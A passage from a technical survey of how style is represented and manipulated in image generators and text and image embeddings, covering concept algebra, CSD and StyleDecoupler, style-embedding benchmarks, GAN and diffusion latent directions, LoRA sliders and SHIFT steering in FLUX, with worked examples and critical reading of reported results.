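3. Taking the logarithm and then the gradient turns the product into a sum:

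s[x](y) = s_Z(y) + s_W(y) + s₀(y)

The last term is the same for every prompt. So at a given y, changing from one style to another adds the same vector regardless of the subject.

### Replacing only the style

Let P(y) be the projection onto the style subspace at y, meaning the space spanned by all differences between style terms there. To restyle a picture, Wang and colleagues replace the original prompt's score with

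s_edit(y) = (I − P(y)) s[original](y) + P(y) s[new](y)

where I leaves a vector unchanged. In the toy model with subject first and style second, let the original score be the house photo (4, 0) and the new one the cat watercolour (1, 2). Projecting onto the second number gives (4, 2), a watercolour of the house. The unbalanced difference in means, (−3, 2), had turned the same house into a cat.

The toy example works because style and content are at right angles, which separability does not guarantee. If they are not, part of the difference between the two subjects projects onto the style subspace and distorts the style. Naming the same subject in both prompts removes this error, but then s_edit equals s[new], so a user could just type the new prompt. The projection is useful when a prompt breaks the assumptions. For example, asking for a nuclear power plant in Baroque style can also alter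 the plant, and the projection discards the part of the change that lies outside the style subspace.

To estimate that subspace, Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that share a subject and differ in style, such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style". Subtracting the score of one prompt from each of the others cancels the content term and s₀, leaving only differences in style. They used 28 style names suggested by ChatGPT and kept the few directions that accounted for most of the variation among the differences. The procedure is slow because it repeats this calculation at every denoising step.

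They tested concept algebra in Stable Diffusion on pairings of style and subject that are rare in training data. They combined seven styles, including Gothic stained glass and Victorian botanical illustration, with seven subjects, including a jazz concert and a train station, to make 49 pairs. Ten raters saw a reference image for the style, another for the content, and the results of three methods in random order. On average, the raters preferred concept algebra in 48% of cases, direct prompting in 16%, and a method that adds the style's score without projection in 16%. They judged all three bad in the remaining 20%.

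The result supports the projection, but the raters gave one ranking for style and content together, so it does not show how well each was preserved. Concept algebra also used the original prompt alone for the first 20% of the steps, to preserve content. Wang and colleagues do not describe doing this for the other methods, so it may account for some of the difference.

Other examples concern concepts besides style, and the evidence for them is a set of sample pictures. Replacing the sex component of the mathematician prompt with that of "a person" produced both men and women. Averaging the scores for a male and a female nurse produced androgynous figures, although no prompt described them.

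### How many dimensions style could need

The same derivation limits the size of the style subspace. With L possible styles, the style term for any mixture of them is a weighted average of L vectors. Because the weights add up to 1, the differences between these averages lie in the span of L − 1 vectors, so the subspace has at most L − 1 dimensions.

The limit is much lower when a style consists of parts that act independently on the image. Five palettes, four kinds of brushwork and three kinds of lighting make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 styles. Without assuming independence, these could take up 59 dimensions. If the parts are independent, each contributes its own term to the score, and the limit is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Ten prompts would be enough to span the subspace, one for a reference style and one for each alternative palette, brushwork and lighting.

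Independence is a strong assumption. Candlelight, for example, changes the apparent palette. Nine dimensions is also only an upper limit, and the number that styles occupy in practice has to be measured.

### Styles that depend on their subject

Wang and colleagues also give sex across species as a case where separability fails. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so no part of an image shows sex independently of species. They estimated a sex subspace from "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass", but using it to edit a portrait of a nurse failed to make the nurse male.

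Some styles should do better on this test than others. Film grain or a sepia tint can be specified without knowing the subject. Caricature is closer to the deer, because it exaggerates whatever is unusual about a face, perhaps the nose in one and the ears in another. Similarly, in text, "child" has the casual counterpart "kid", but "photosynthesis" has none, and Elizabethan English had no word for a smartphone. The definition of causal separability for words also fails where a combination has no natural output.

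Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, reached a compatible result for methods that add scores. To generate an oil painting of a particular dog, these methods add the score for the dog to the score for oil paintings and subtract the score for generic images. The combined distribution is correct if some invertible change of features gives each concept its own independent block, even if those features are unknown. The condition fails for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" because both control the subject, and combining them produced strange results. Bradley and colleagues report that combining a style with a subject consistently works well in practice.

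### A different subspace at every noisy image

In Concept Algebra, a style need not correspond to a single vector. The score depends on the noisy image y, so the style subspace can change from one noisy image to the next and between steps in generating one picture. Suppose an image is a single number y, and photographs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If watercolours have mean 2 and the same standard deviation, the difference between the two scores is 2 at every y, and one fixed vector is enough. If watercolours have mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the difference becomes 0.5 + 0.75y. This is 2 when y = 2 but −1 when y = −2, so its sign depends on the image.

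The theory must also hold at every noise level, which Wang and colleagues assume. Bradley and colleagues show that it may not, because noise can mix features that are independent in finished pictures. They could guarantee that ordinary denoising produces the correct combination only when the independent features are the original coordinates or a rotation of them. The score is also only the output of the denoising network, so its additivity doesn't show whether any layer inside the network has a style direction.

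## Reading style from a model without changing it

Researchers cannot tell from theory alone whether the layers of a trained network contain a style direction, so they have examined trained networks without changing them. Some compare activations directly, by distance or clustering, and others train a probe on them. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations.

### CLIP, DINO and CSD

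Most studies of images start from an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a network computes for a whole picture. CLIP learned its embeddings by matching images to their captions. DINO learned from images alone, by giving similar embeddings to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. Neither network generates images, though some diffusion models can generate a picture from a CLIP embedding. Somepalli and colleagues made a third embedding, CSD, by training CLIP further on 511,921 images with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. Images that share a tag have similar CSD embeddings after this training.

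They compared the three on WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 works by 1,119 artists. For each of 16,006 query paintings, they found the remaining work with the most similar embedding and checked whether it was by the same artist. Random guessing would be right 0.09% of the time. Among networks of equal size, the artists matched for 44.0% of queries with DINO, 52.2% with CLIP and 56.2% with CSD. The rate was 64.6% with a larger CSD network and 25.9% with Gram matrices. In a smaller multiple-choice version of the test, 30 people without art training did worse than most of the networks.

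This test does not isolate style, because artists return to the same subjects. CSD often confused Monet, Loiseau and Sisley, who shared an Impressionist style but also all painted many landscapes. Somepalli and colleagues also tested CSD and CLIP on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. When the prompt asked only for a painting in an artist's style, CSD's closest match was labelled with that artist in 24.5% of cases. When the prompt also asked for a dog, the figure fell to 4.9%, compared with 2.3% for CLIP. Part of the drop may occur because Stable Diffusion imitates artists badly on subjects they never painted.

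The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* uses pictures of the same objects in many styles, so subject doesn't help identify style. With raw activations from the late layers of five networks, including CLIP and a recent DINO, a picture's nearest neighbour shared its style less than 1% of the time. A linear map from the same activations to 256 numbers, trained on style labels, raised this to about 88%. The raw activations already contained the style information, but differences in subject were much larger than differences in style. The same would happen in the toy model of cats and houses if the subject number ranged over hundreds and the style number only from 0 to 2. Nearest neighbours would nearly always share a subject, but a probe could ignore the subject number.

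The 88% result covers style only in the narrow sense of filter statistics, because the styled pictures were made with adaptive instance normalisation. Larger probes that read from deeper layers were better at detecting style, but their wrong answers more often showed the same kind of object as the query, so they were still picking up content.

### Separating content from style in CLIP

If CLIP records both style and content while DINO records mainly content, subtracting one from the other should leave style. Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *StyleDecoupler*, tried this without retraining CLIP. For each image, they added CLIP's image embedding to its embedding of a description of the style written by GPT-4o, and scaled the sum to length 1. Call this vector s. A second vector, c, combines a DINO embedding, which they had trained to align with CLIP's space, with a description of the content. The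 style vector is then a rescaled version of

s − α (s · c) c, where α = max(0, 1 − s · c)

With α = 1, this would be a full projection, leaving nothing along c. With the chosen α, an overlap of s · c shrinks to (s · c)² before rescaling. An overlap of 0.2 drops to 0.04, but one of 0.9 drops only to 0.81, so the method removes proportionally less when style and content overlap more. Jia and colleagues chose this α to preserve correlations that belong to the style. Because c differs from image to image, the method does not identify a single content subspace for all images.

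On WikiArt, StyleDecoupler found the right artist in 63.6% of cases, against 58.4% for CLIP and 63.1% for CSD. Most of the gain over CLIP came from the written descriptions, which alone raised the score to 62.1%. GPT-4o may recognise famous paintings, so its descriptions could include information that isn't visible in the picture. Without descriptions, the DINO step raised CLIP's score to 60.8%.

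DINO is also a doubtful reference for pure content. DINOv2, the version Jia and colleagues used, finds the right artist for 40.0% of WikiArt queries by itself. Either it retains a good deal of style, which undermines the subtraction, or an artist's subjects are enough to identify the artist, which undermines the benchmark.

Jia and colleagues also collected 280,000 artworks with better coverage of non-Western traditions. On this collection, CSD scored 60.2%, compared with 66.8% for the CLIP model it started from. On Chinese art, CSD scored 37.8%, the CLIP model 52.5%, and StyleDecoupler 63.9%. CSD seems to measure the kinds of style in its training data, which matters because many studies of generated images use it to measure style.

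Ma, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *SCFlow*, approached separation from the other end, by training a network to merge style with content. They rendered 10,000 photographs in each of 51 styles, which gave them every combination. Each training example uses the CLIP embeddings of three pictures: one with the desired content in some arbitrary style, one with the desired style and arbitrary content, and one with both. The first two together form the starting point x₀, and two copies of the third form the end point x₁. At points along the line

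x(t) = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

the network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀. Following the predicted velocities forwards merges a content and a style. Following them backwards from two copies of one picture's embedding produces a content embedding and a style embedding, although the network never trained on separation. The backward run cannot restore the arbitrary style and content that merging discarded, and Ma and colleagues found that it fills them in with something close to the average over the dataset.

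To test the result, they clustered the embeddings without using labels, then measured how well the clusters agreed with the true labels on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* with a successor called CAtFM, which adds a contrastive training term based on the style and content labels.

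| Embedding | Agreement with 25 styles | Agreement with 25 contents |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| CSD | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| SCFlow, 2025 test | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| SCFlow, 2026 test | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Label-based training without a flow | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CAtFM | 0.95 | 0.96 |

A model can score well here and still have serious faults. Li and colleagues matched embeddings to written descriptions and found SCFlow less accurate than plain CLIP, at 60% against 68% for styles and 49% against 75% for contents. On 14 styles absent from training, SCFlow scored 39% and CLIP 66%. SCFlow's embeddings formed tidy groups, but the groups no longer matched their intended meanings, and images generated from its style embeddings still contained recognisable objects. CAtFM beat CLIP on all three comparisons, scoring 89% for styles, 77% for contents and 72% for new styles.

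The network trained on labels without a flow, using a standard method called margin loss, nearly matched CAtFM at clustering. But on WikiArt its closest match had the right label only 42% of the time, against 68% for CLIP and 71% for CAtFM. Good clustering on the training styles is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognize style in general. SCFlow and CAtFM are 12-layer networks that can transform embeddings in nonlinear ways, so their success shows that CLIP embeddings contain enough information to separate many styles from many contents, but not that style is a direction in CLIP.

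Style can also be read from an image generator. *DiffSim* (2024) uses a diffusion model to compare the styles of two images without further training.

### Style across the layers of a vision–language model

A vision–language model passes an image through a vision encoder and then through the layers of a language model, which writes an answer. The 2025 paper *Interpreting style–content parsing in vision–language models* uses tools from neuroscience to trace style and content through one such model. The vision encoder preserved style strongly while becoming more selective for content, and the language layers amplified content at the expense of style. Prompts shifted the balance only modestly, and content remained dominant in the deeper layers.

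This seems to conflict with *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026), which reports probes for aesthetic attributes at each layer. Probes on the language layers did better than probes on the vision encoder for most attributes and were not far behind on the rest, such as vivid colour in one small model. The attributes include content as well as colour, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Both could be right even about style, because a signal can take up a shrinking share of an activation and still be easy for a probe to read, as in the Toronto experiment.

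### Text embeddings that are meant to ignore topic

Few collections of text show the same content in many styles, so researchers often use authorship as a substitute. They assume that one person's texts share a style, and train a network to give those texts similar embeddings. LUAR, a widely used model, was trained this way on millions of Reddit posts. But people, like Monet, often return to the same subjects, so the embeddings can reflect topic as well as style.

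Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested how much networks trained to recognize style rely on topic by varying the training comparisons. Each comparison consists of a post, another post by the same author, and a post by someone else. A network trained with third posts from anywhere on Reddit scored 0.77 at distinguishing same-author pairs from different-author pairs, where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from a single conversation, so much of its apparent skill depended on topic. A network trained with third posts from the same conversation as the first scored 0.71 and 0.69 on the two tests. Even this control is imperfect, because content can still distinguish people within a conversation. If one participant writes "my husband" and another "my wife", they are probably different people, whatever their styles.

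Wegmann and colleagues then devised a test of whether an embedding reflects style more than content. For example, the starting sentence might be "gonna be late, sorry". One option, "I apologise, but I shall be late", has the same content in a different style. The other, "u seen my keys?", has a similar style but different content. An embedding passes if it places the starting sentence closer to the second option. Random choices would pass half the time, but RoBERTa, the general-purpose language network they started from, passed only 5% of the time. The best of their trained versions passed 42% of the time, so it still matched sentences by content more often than by style.

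RoBERTa did much better when content could not interfere. When it had to match two sentences to two others by style alone, it was right 80% of the time, compared with about 71% for the versions Wegmann and colleagues trained. They traced part of this drop to ambiguous test items. Their training mainly changed how much weight the embedding gave to style relative to content, rather than adding knowledge of style.

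*StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write cleaner pairs. For each of 40 features, such as active voice or contractions, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of near-paraphrases in which only one text had the feature. Human judges agreed with the labels 92% of the time. The final model was trained on both these pairs and Wegmann's Reddit data. The share of correct choices on the test of style against content was as follows.

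| Feature | LUAR | Wegmann and colleagues | StyleDistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Simplicity | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Contractions | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Emoji | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Average | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Wegmann's average is 0.22 here but 0.42 in the original paper because Patel and colleagues weight the features equally, while the original test has eight times as many formality items as contraction items. All three embeddings score below 0.5 on everything except formality. StyleDistance's gains come partly from training on the features being tested. A version trained only on GPT-4's pairs averaged 0.31, but only 0.22 when its training left out 6 of the 40 features, and its score on contractions fell from 0.22 to zero. Some of the 40, such as positive sentiment and sarcasm, arguably concern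 what a sentence says rather than its style.

The test is somewhat unfair to LUAR, which is meant for longer texts. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) argues that an author's style only shows over enough writing, since a single sentence rarely contains enough numbers or abbreviations to reveal a habit. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026), LUAR scored 0.76 at recognising blog authors from one post and 0.96 from five. A baseline that compared word frequencies scored 0.54, so shared vocabulary alone does not explain LUAR's success on that collection. LUAR scores are still hard to compare between short and long texts because they depend on length.

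These embeddings can treat quite superficial features as style. Wegmann and colleagues used their best embedding to sort 14,756 posts into seven clusters. In one cluster, 97% of the posts lacked a final punctuation mark, and in another, 90% used a curly apostrophe, which may depend more on a person's phone than on how they write. The original RoBERTa grouped posts mainly by length, averaging 15 characters in one cluster and 1,278 in another. The training largely removed that effect.

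These flaws carry over to studies that use the embeddings to measure style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) selects a version of LUAR from several candidates because it best separates pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. Wegmann's experiments showed that a network can do well on that test while relying on topic, so an imitation that copies an author's favourite subjects might score well for style. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) reduces this risk by reporting LUAR, Wegmann's embedding and StyleDistance together, and by separately checking how much wording the output shares with the example it imitates.

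### Adversarial removal

Another way to keep unwanted information out of an embedding is to train the encoder, the network that computes the embedding, against a probe. This probe, called the *adversary*, is a second network trained to predict the unwanted attribute from the embedding. The encoder is trained both to do its main task and to make the adversary's predictions fail. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the attribute appears to be gone.

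Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that embeddings can still encode an attribute when the adversary used in training can barely predict it. They trained encoders on tweets for tasks such as predicting sentiment, against adversaries that predicted the writer's race, gender or age. The race labels came partly from the words in the tweets, so they overlapped with dialect. By the end of training, the adversaries were close to chance. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its embeddings, which recovered the attributes well above chance. Stronger adversaries made the attributes harder to recover but did not reliably remove them.

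The encoder is trained to fool only the current adversary, and it can do this by encoding the information in a form that adversary does not yet detect. Once the encoder stops changing, a new classifier can be trained to detect it. Lample, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern for the sentiment of reviews in *Multiple-Attribute Text Rewriting*. The more weight they gave to fooling the adversary, the worse the adversary performed, but a classifier trained afterwards could still easily detect the sentiment. Their own system could still rewrite text with chosen attributes after they dropped the adversary, so controlling an attribute evidently did not require removing it from the encoding.

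CSD's agreement of 0.19 with content labels means that its clusters do not follow content, but its embeddings may still contain content information. To rule that out, one would have to train new probes to predict content from the embeddings and see them fail. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) says that whether style and content can be separated at all is still an open question in authorship research.

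### Finding style axes without labels

All these methods start with someone's list of styles or authors. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, instead looked for the ways a language model's own answers vary. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Give the model one prompt, such as a request for a message celebrating a project launch, and sample 30 answers with the randomness turned up.
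2. Average the activations at the second-to-last layer over all the tokens of each answer, which gives 30 points.
3. Apply *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. Keep these two.
4. Generate new text while adding a positive or negative multiple of each direction to the activations, and have a Llama model name the main stylistic difference between the two results in one word.

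The last step steers the model, so the labels describe how a direction changes the output as well as what it represents. For the project-launch prompt, moving along one direction changed the greeting from "Hey Team!" to "Greetings esteemed colleagues", and the Llama model labelled that direction formality.

To test whether people care about these axes, Mallavarapu and Gu asked eight participants which stylistic "sliders" they would want for each of 20 prompts. They counted a discovered label as a match if its text embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65 with that of a requested slider. For Qwen3.5-4B, the best of four models, 72.8% of the labels matched, averaged over nine repetitions. The two axes covered 43.6% of what a participant asked for on a given prompt, compared with a maximum of about 51.7% for any two axes. In a second round, participants rated how well the generated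 text fitted its label, and 75.6% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

The 72.8% depends heavily on the matching threshold. Mallavarapu and Gu chose 0.65 so that near-synonyms such as "sarcasm" and "snarkiness" (cosine about 0.68) would match, but they acknowledge that the data have no natural cut-off. In a single repetition with 40 labels, 25 matched at 0.65, 14 at 0.85 and 10 when the words had to be identical. Matching is also fairly easy because each prompt had about 31 requests (eight people averaging 3.9 each), and a generic label such as "formality" has a good chance of resembling one of them. The finding that 82.5% of the axes reappeared across repetitions depends on the same threshold.

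Mallavarapu and Gu also applied principal component analysis to ordinary text embeddings of the 30 answers, and only 38.4% of the resulting labels matched under the same threshold. These axes mostly tracked length and shared vocabulary. This lower match rate suggests that the model's activations organise style more prominently than those embeddings do. However, the embeddings came from an encoder built to compare meanings, and a style embedding such as StyleDistance would have been a stronger baseline. Mallavarapu and Gu did not control for length and formatting in the activations either, so some of the apparent style axes may partly reflect them.

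The result also varied between models. Qwen2.5-3B came close to 70%, while DeepSeek-7B-Chat reached only 35.3%, slightly below the text-embedding baseline for Qwen3.5. In DeepSeek, the two leading directions mostly reflected structure and format. Mallavarapu and Gu suggest that its training tied style to format, but they examined only the first two directions. Style could still be readable from later directions, just as it was readable with a trained probe in image networks where raw distances had not revealed it.

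### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe may read information that plays no part in the network's output, like the unused third number in the toy model. The style probe in the Toronto experiment has about 197,000 weights (768 × 256). It read style even from a DINO network, although DINO training rewards a network for ignoring some changes of colour.

In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) partly tested whether models use the style information that can be read from them. They asked vision–language models to name the style of an artwork, and broke the activations for small patches of each picture into combinations of recurring visual concepts. A linear probe could predict the model's answer from these concepts with up to 95% accuracy. This is not very surprising, because they took the activations as the model was producing the name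 of the style, and accuracy peaked at the final layer, where the answer has to be nearly readable already for the model to give it.

In their second, more informative experiment, they divided each picture into 16 patches and blurred the four most strongly associated with the correct style. This lowered the model's confidence in that style more than blurring four random patches did. But blurring also hides what a patch depicts, and some of the concepts were about subject matter, such as surreal landscapes with hybrid creatures. They also shifted the activations of single patches along the concept vectors, and the effects on the model's answer agreed with the probe's weights. This is evidence that the models use those directions to name a style, but a generator may use different directions to produce one.

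## Moving images along a style direction

The most direct way to test whether a generator has a style direction is to add a vector to its internal representation and look at the resulting image. Researchers first did this with GANs, where a single code determines the whole image. Most of those experiments were about faces rather than style in the ordinary sense, but later methods for diffusion models draw heavily on them.

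### StyleGAN and its "styles"

In the earliest GANs, the code z goes directly into the generator. The training procedure draws z from a fixed distribution, usually a normal one, so the codes form a round cloud whatever the training pictures look like. If those pictures include few men with long hair, the generator has to warp the space so that few codes produce a man with long hair. Moving along a straight line through the cloud may then change the picture suddenly.

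StyleGAN, introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), first passes z through a *mapping network*, which produces a second code, w, in a space called W. Because w doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, the mapping network can undo some of the warping.

StyleGAN also changes how the code enters the generator. Throughout the generator, learned linear maps turn w into a scale and an offset for each filter, which the network applies by adaptive instance normalisation. According to *A review of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs) and its applications* (2021), the mapping network has 8 layers and the generator itself has 18.

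In style transfer, the scale and offset come from a painting, which is why StyleGAN's designers called them "styles". In StyleGAN they come from w, and they also control much of what is usually called content. The generator starts from the same learned constant for every picture, so the scale and offset have to determine pose and identity too. As *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) explains, only small random details such as freckles have a separate source, which is noise that the network adds at each pixel.

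The generator's layers partly separate style from content. In *style mixing*, the generator uses one code, w₁, for some layers and another, w₂, for the rest. The early, coarse layers mostly set pose and face shape, while the late, fine layers mostly set the colour scheme and small-scale texture.

The StyleGAN paper uses *perceptual path length* to test whether W is straighter than the space of z. This is the total change in the picture over small steps from one code to another. The total is large when the path passes through pictures that resemble neither end. For the version of StyleGAN with pixel noise, the path through W was much shorter than the path through z in a traditional generator. A second measure, based on how well a flat boundary separates codes with and without an attribute, also improved with a mapping network. Neither measure distinguishes style from content, so a short path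 shows only that pictures change gradually.

### Finding directions in a GAN

InterFaceGAN, a method from *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), finds directions with a classifier.

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Have a separate network score each face for an attribute, such as glasses.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the code alone.
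4. Take the vector n at right angles to the classifier's boundary. Adding a multiple of n to any face's code should add or remove the attribute.

The sample had to be large partly because one of the generators rarely produced glasses. The longer version of the paper, *InterFaceGAN* (2020), states the main assumption that every yes-or-no attribute has a flat boundary. The attributes were pose, smile, age, gender and glasses, and each had a single vector that was used for all faces.

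Attributes that occur together in the training photographs tend to have overlapping directions. Those for age, gender and glasses overlapped considerably, so adding glasses could also make a face look older. *UnGANable* (2022), which studies defences against this kind of editing, gives the correction. If n₁ is the direction for glasses and n₂ the direction for age, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

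n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

For example, let n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and n₂ = (0, 1). A step along n₁ raises the age score by 0.6. The corrected direction is (0.8, 0), which leaves the age score unchanged. This guarantee covers only the linear classifier's score. If apparent age depends nonlinearly on the code, the face can still look older.

GANSpace (2020) finds directions without labels by computing the principal components of many sampled codes w. A person then names each component after seeing what it does. Applying a component only to certain layers can separate effects that it would otherwise combine, such as changes in colour and pose. But the leading components do not necessarily relate to style.

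StyleSpace works with the individual scale values that StyleGAN computes from w. Changing a single value often altered one local feature, such as hair colour, and left the rest of the face much the same. In a standard test of disentanglement, these values scored better than W, and W scored better than z, so how well a direction isolates one feature depends on the space in which it is found.

StyleGAN-NADA addressed style more directly by taking the direction from CLIP. It begins with two phrases, such as "photo" and "sketch", and subtracts one text embedding from the other. It then copies the generator and trains the copy so that, for each code w,

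CLIP(new picture) − CLIP(original picture)

points the same way as the text difference. After training, every code that used to produce a photograph of a face produces a sketch of one.

In CLIP's space, the target direction is the same for every picture. But training changes the generator's weights, so this does not show that the GAN already had a direction for sketches. The text difference also contains whatever else CLIP associates with the word "sketch", and the generator cannot separate the style from the rest.

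### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

Earlier diffusion models denoise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a small grid and then enlarges it. *Skip connections* carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. Kwon and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in the space of activations at the bottleneck, where the grid is smallest, and named this space *h-space*. They trained a small network to produce a change Δh in these activations that moves the image along the difference between two CLIP text embeddings, much as in StyleGAN-NADA, but they did not change the diffusion model's weights.

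Applying Δh to the whole denoising step had little effect. Each step combines an estimate of the finished picture with an estimate of the remaining noise, and the changes to the two largely cancelled out. Kwon and colleagues therefore changed only the estimate of the finished picture.

They then tested whether Δh behaved like a direction. A change computed for one image had a similar effect on others. Doubling it strengthened the effect, reversing it gave roughly the opposite effect, and adding two changes combined their effects. A single change averaged over many images and denoising steps worked about as well as separate changes. The examples included smiles, ages and painted portraits. Each model was trained on only one kind of picture, such as faces or churches, so the tests showed that a vector could work across different faces, for example, but not across cats and houses.

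At the end of 2022, *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* could cite only two studies of disentanglement in diffusion models, one of which learned a shift at an intermediate U-Net layer. In 2024, *Learn Once, Edit Anywhere* still counted only a handful of disentangled directions. Dalva, Venkatesh and Yanardag add in *FluxSpace* that methods built on h-space have had limited use in large text-to-image models, and that bottleneck activations can still mix attributes.

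### Sliders

Concept Sliders (2023) put the direction in the model's weights using LoRA, which adds a small, low-rank correction to each of a network's weight matrices. The user writes a pair of opposite prompts, and training adjusts the correction so that the model's noise prediction moves towards one prompt and away from the other. Pairs of images can replace the prompts, which helps when an effect is hard to describe. At generation time, the user multiplies the correction by any number, like moving a slider.

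A fixed change of weights is not a fixed change of activations. If a layer multiplies its input z by W, the corrected layer computes

(W + a ΔW) z = W z + a ΔW z

and the added term depends on z. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, point out that the simplest LoRA, of rank one, adds the same direction to every input but in different amounts. A slider for watercolour could therefore have a large effect on some subjects and very little on others. That is more flexible than steering, but also makes a successful slider weaker evidence that style is a single direction in activation space.

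SliderSpace, from 2025, does not need a list of attributes. It generates many pictures from one prompt, applies principal component analysis to their CLIP embeddings, and trains one slider for each component. The sliders therefore reflect the differences that are largest in CLIP's embeddings. Mallavarapu and Gu searched for style axes in language models in a similar way, but they used the model's own activations.

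### Two routes through FLUX

Many recent generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which treats patches of the image as tokens. In FLUX.1, a text encoder called T5 turns each text token of the prompt into a list of numbers, and CLIP turns the whole prompt into a single *pooled embedding*. The first 19 blocks process text and image tokens in separate *streams*, but attention gives each token information from both. The pooled embedding sets scales and offsets inside the blocks, much as w does in StyleGAN.

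Dalva and colleagues edit FLUX without any training, using a different method for each kind of edit. For a detail such as a smile, they run an attention layer on the same noisy image once with the original prompt, once with the editing prompt, and once with no prompt. They remove the part of the editing-prompt output that points along the no-prompt output, then add a multiple of what remains to the original-prompt output. The added vector depends on the noisy image, so it differs for every picture, layer and denoising step.

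For style, they also change the pooled embedding. If c is the embedding of the original prompt and e that of the style, the new embedding is

c′ = (1 − λ) c + λ [e − (c · e / |c|²) c]

where λ, usually 0.5, sets the strength. The term in brackets is the part of e at right angles to c. With c = (2, 0) and e = (1, 1), it is (0, 1), and c′ is (1, 0.5). The style adds nothing along the original prompt, but the original prompt's own contribution has fallen by half.

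The vector at right angles also changes with the prompt, so a comic-book style does not have one direction for all subjects. Dalva and colleagues show portraits in comic and 3D-cartoon styles, with the sitter still recognisable. Their side-by-side comparisons with other editing methods show changes to smiles, glasses and age. As with Fu and colleagues' split, the added part may still carry content even though it is at right angles to the prompt's embedding.

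### SHIFT step by step

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) applies difference-in-means steering to FLUX. A close predecessor, *CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2026), adds vectors to the outputs of *cross-attention*, the layers through which a U-Net reads the prompt. FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, so *SHIFT* adds its vectors to the text stream after each of the first 19 blocks.

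1. Write 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in the style, such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". Run both members of a pair from the same starting noise.
2. Record the text stream after each block. It has 512 tokens with 3,072 numbers each.
3. For each block and token position, average the differences over the 20 pairs and scale the result to length 1. This gives a vector v.
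4. While generating a new picture, add αv to the matching token to strengthen the style or subtract αv to remove it. Then restore the token's original length.
5. Add or subtract a similar difference in the pooled CLIP embedding.

The strength α depends on the prompt. It is the product of a base strength, the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of the prompt and the style, and a factor from a linear classifier that estimates how strongly the style is present. For styles, Konovalova and colleagues set α to zero when the cosine is below 0.2, because the embeddings of different styles lie close together and a weaker rule would also affect neighbouring styles.

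A style in SHIFT is therefore 19 × 512 = 9,728 vectors, plus one for the pooled embedding. The same vectors are used for every subject, but their combined effect may not amount to a single direction. Konovalova and colleagues compared simpler versions when removing the cartoon dog Snoopy, though only in a variant that steers attention outputs. The CLIP score, which measured how well pictures matched the name "Snoopy", started at 28.3. It fell to 15.9 with separate vectors for each token, 22.8 with one averaged vector, and 23.9 with the classifier's own direction, which is what InterFaceGAN uses. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) also takes its vectors from linear classifiers, training a separate one at each layer and denoising step, with age as the example.

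Konovalova and colleagues recorded the vectors at every denoising step but found that those from the first step worked just as well throughout. With FLUX.1 [schnell], a version that needs only four steps, using each step's own vectors and reusing the first step's vectors both lowered the Snoopy score from 28.0 to 18.7. They attribute this to the stability of the model's semantic structure. However, steering only the last two steps lowered the score only to 26.5, and the vectors for those steps pointed in noticeably different directions from the first step's. The first-step vectors may instead do well because the early steps decide the outcome.

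Konovalova and colleagues measured style removal, using the styles of Van Gogh and the contemporary artist Kelly McKernan. They asked GPT-4o whether each picture was in a given artist's style, and compared SHIFT with UCE and ESD, which change the generator's weights.

| Generator and method | Van Gogh recognised | Other older artists recognised | McKernan recognised | Other modern artists recognised |
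|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell], unchanged | 80% | 85% | 88% | 86% |
| UCE | 23% | 75% | 62% | 64% |
| SHIFT | 20% | 81% | 30% | 75% |
| FLUX.1 [dev], unchanged | 68% | 80% | 88% | 81% |
| ESD | 20% | 64% | 68% | 67% |
| SHIFT | 10% | 76% | 32% | 68% |

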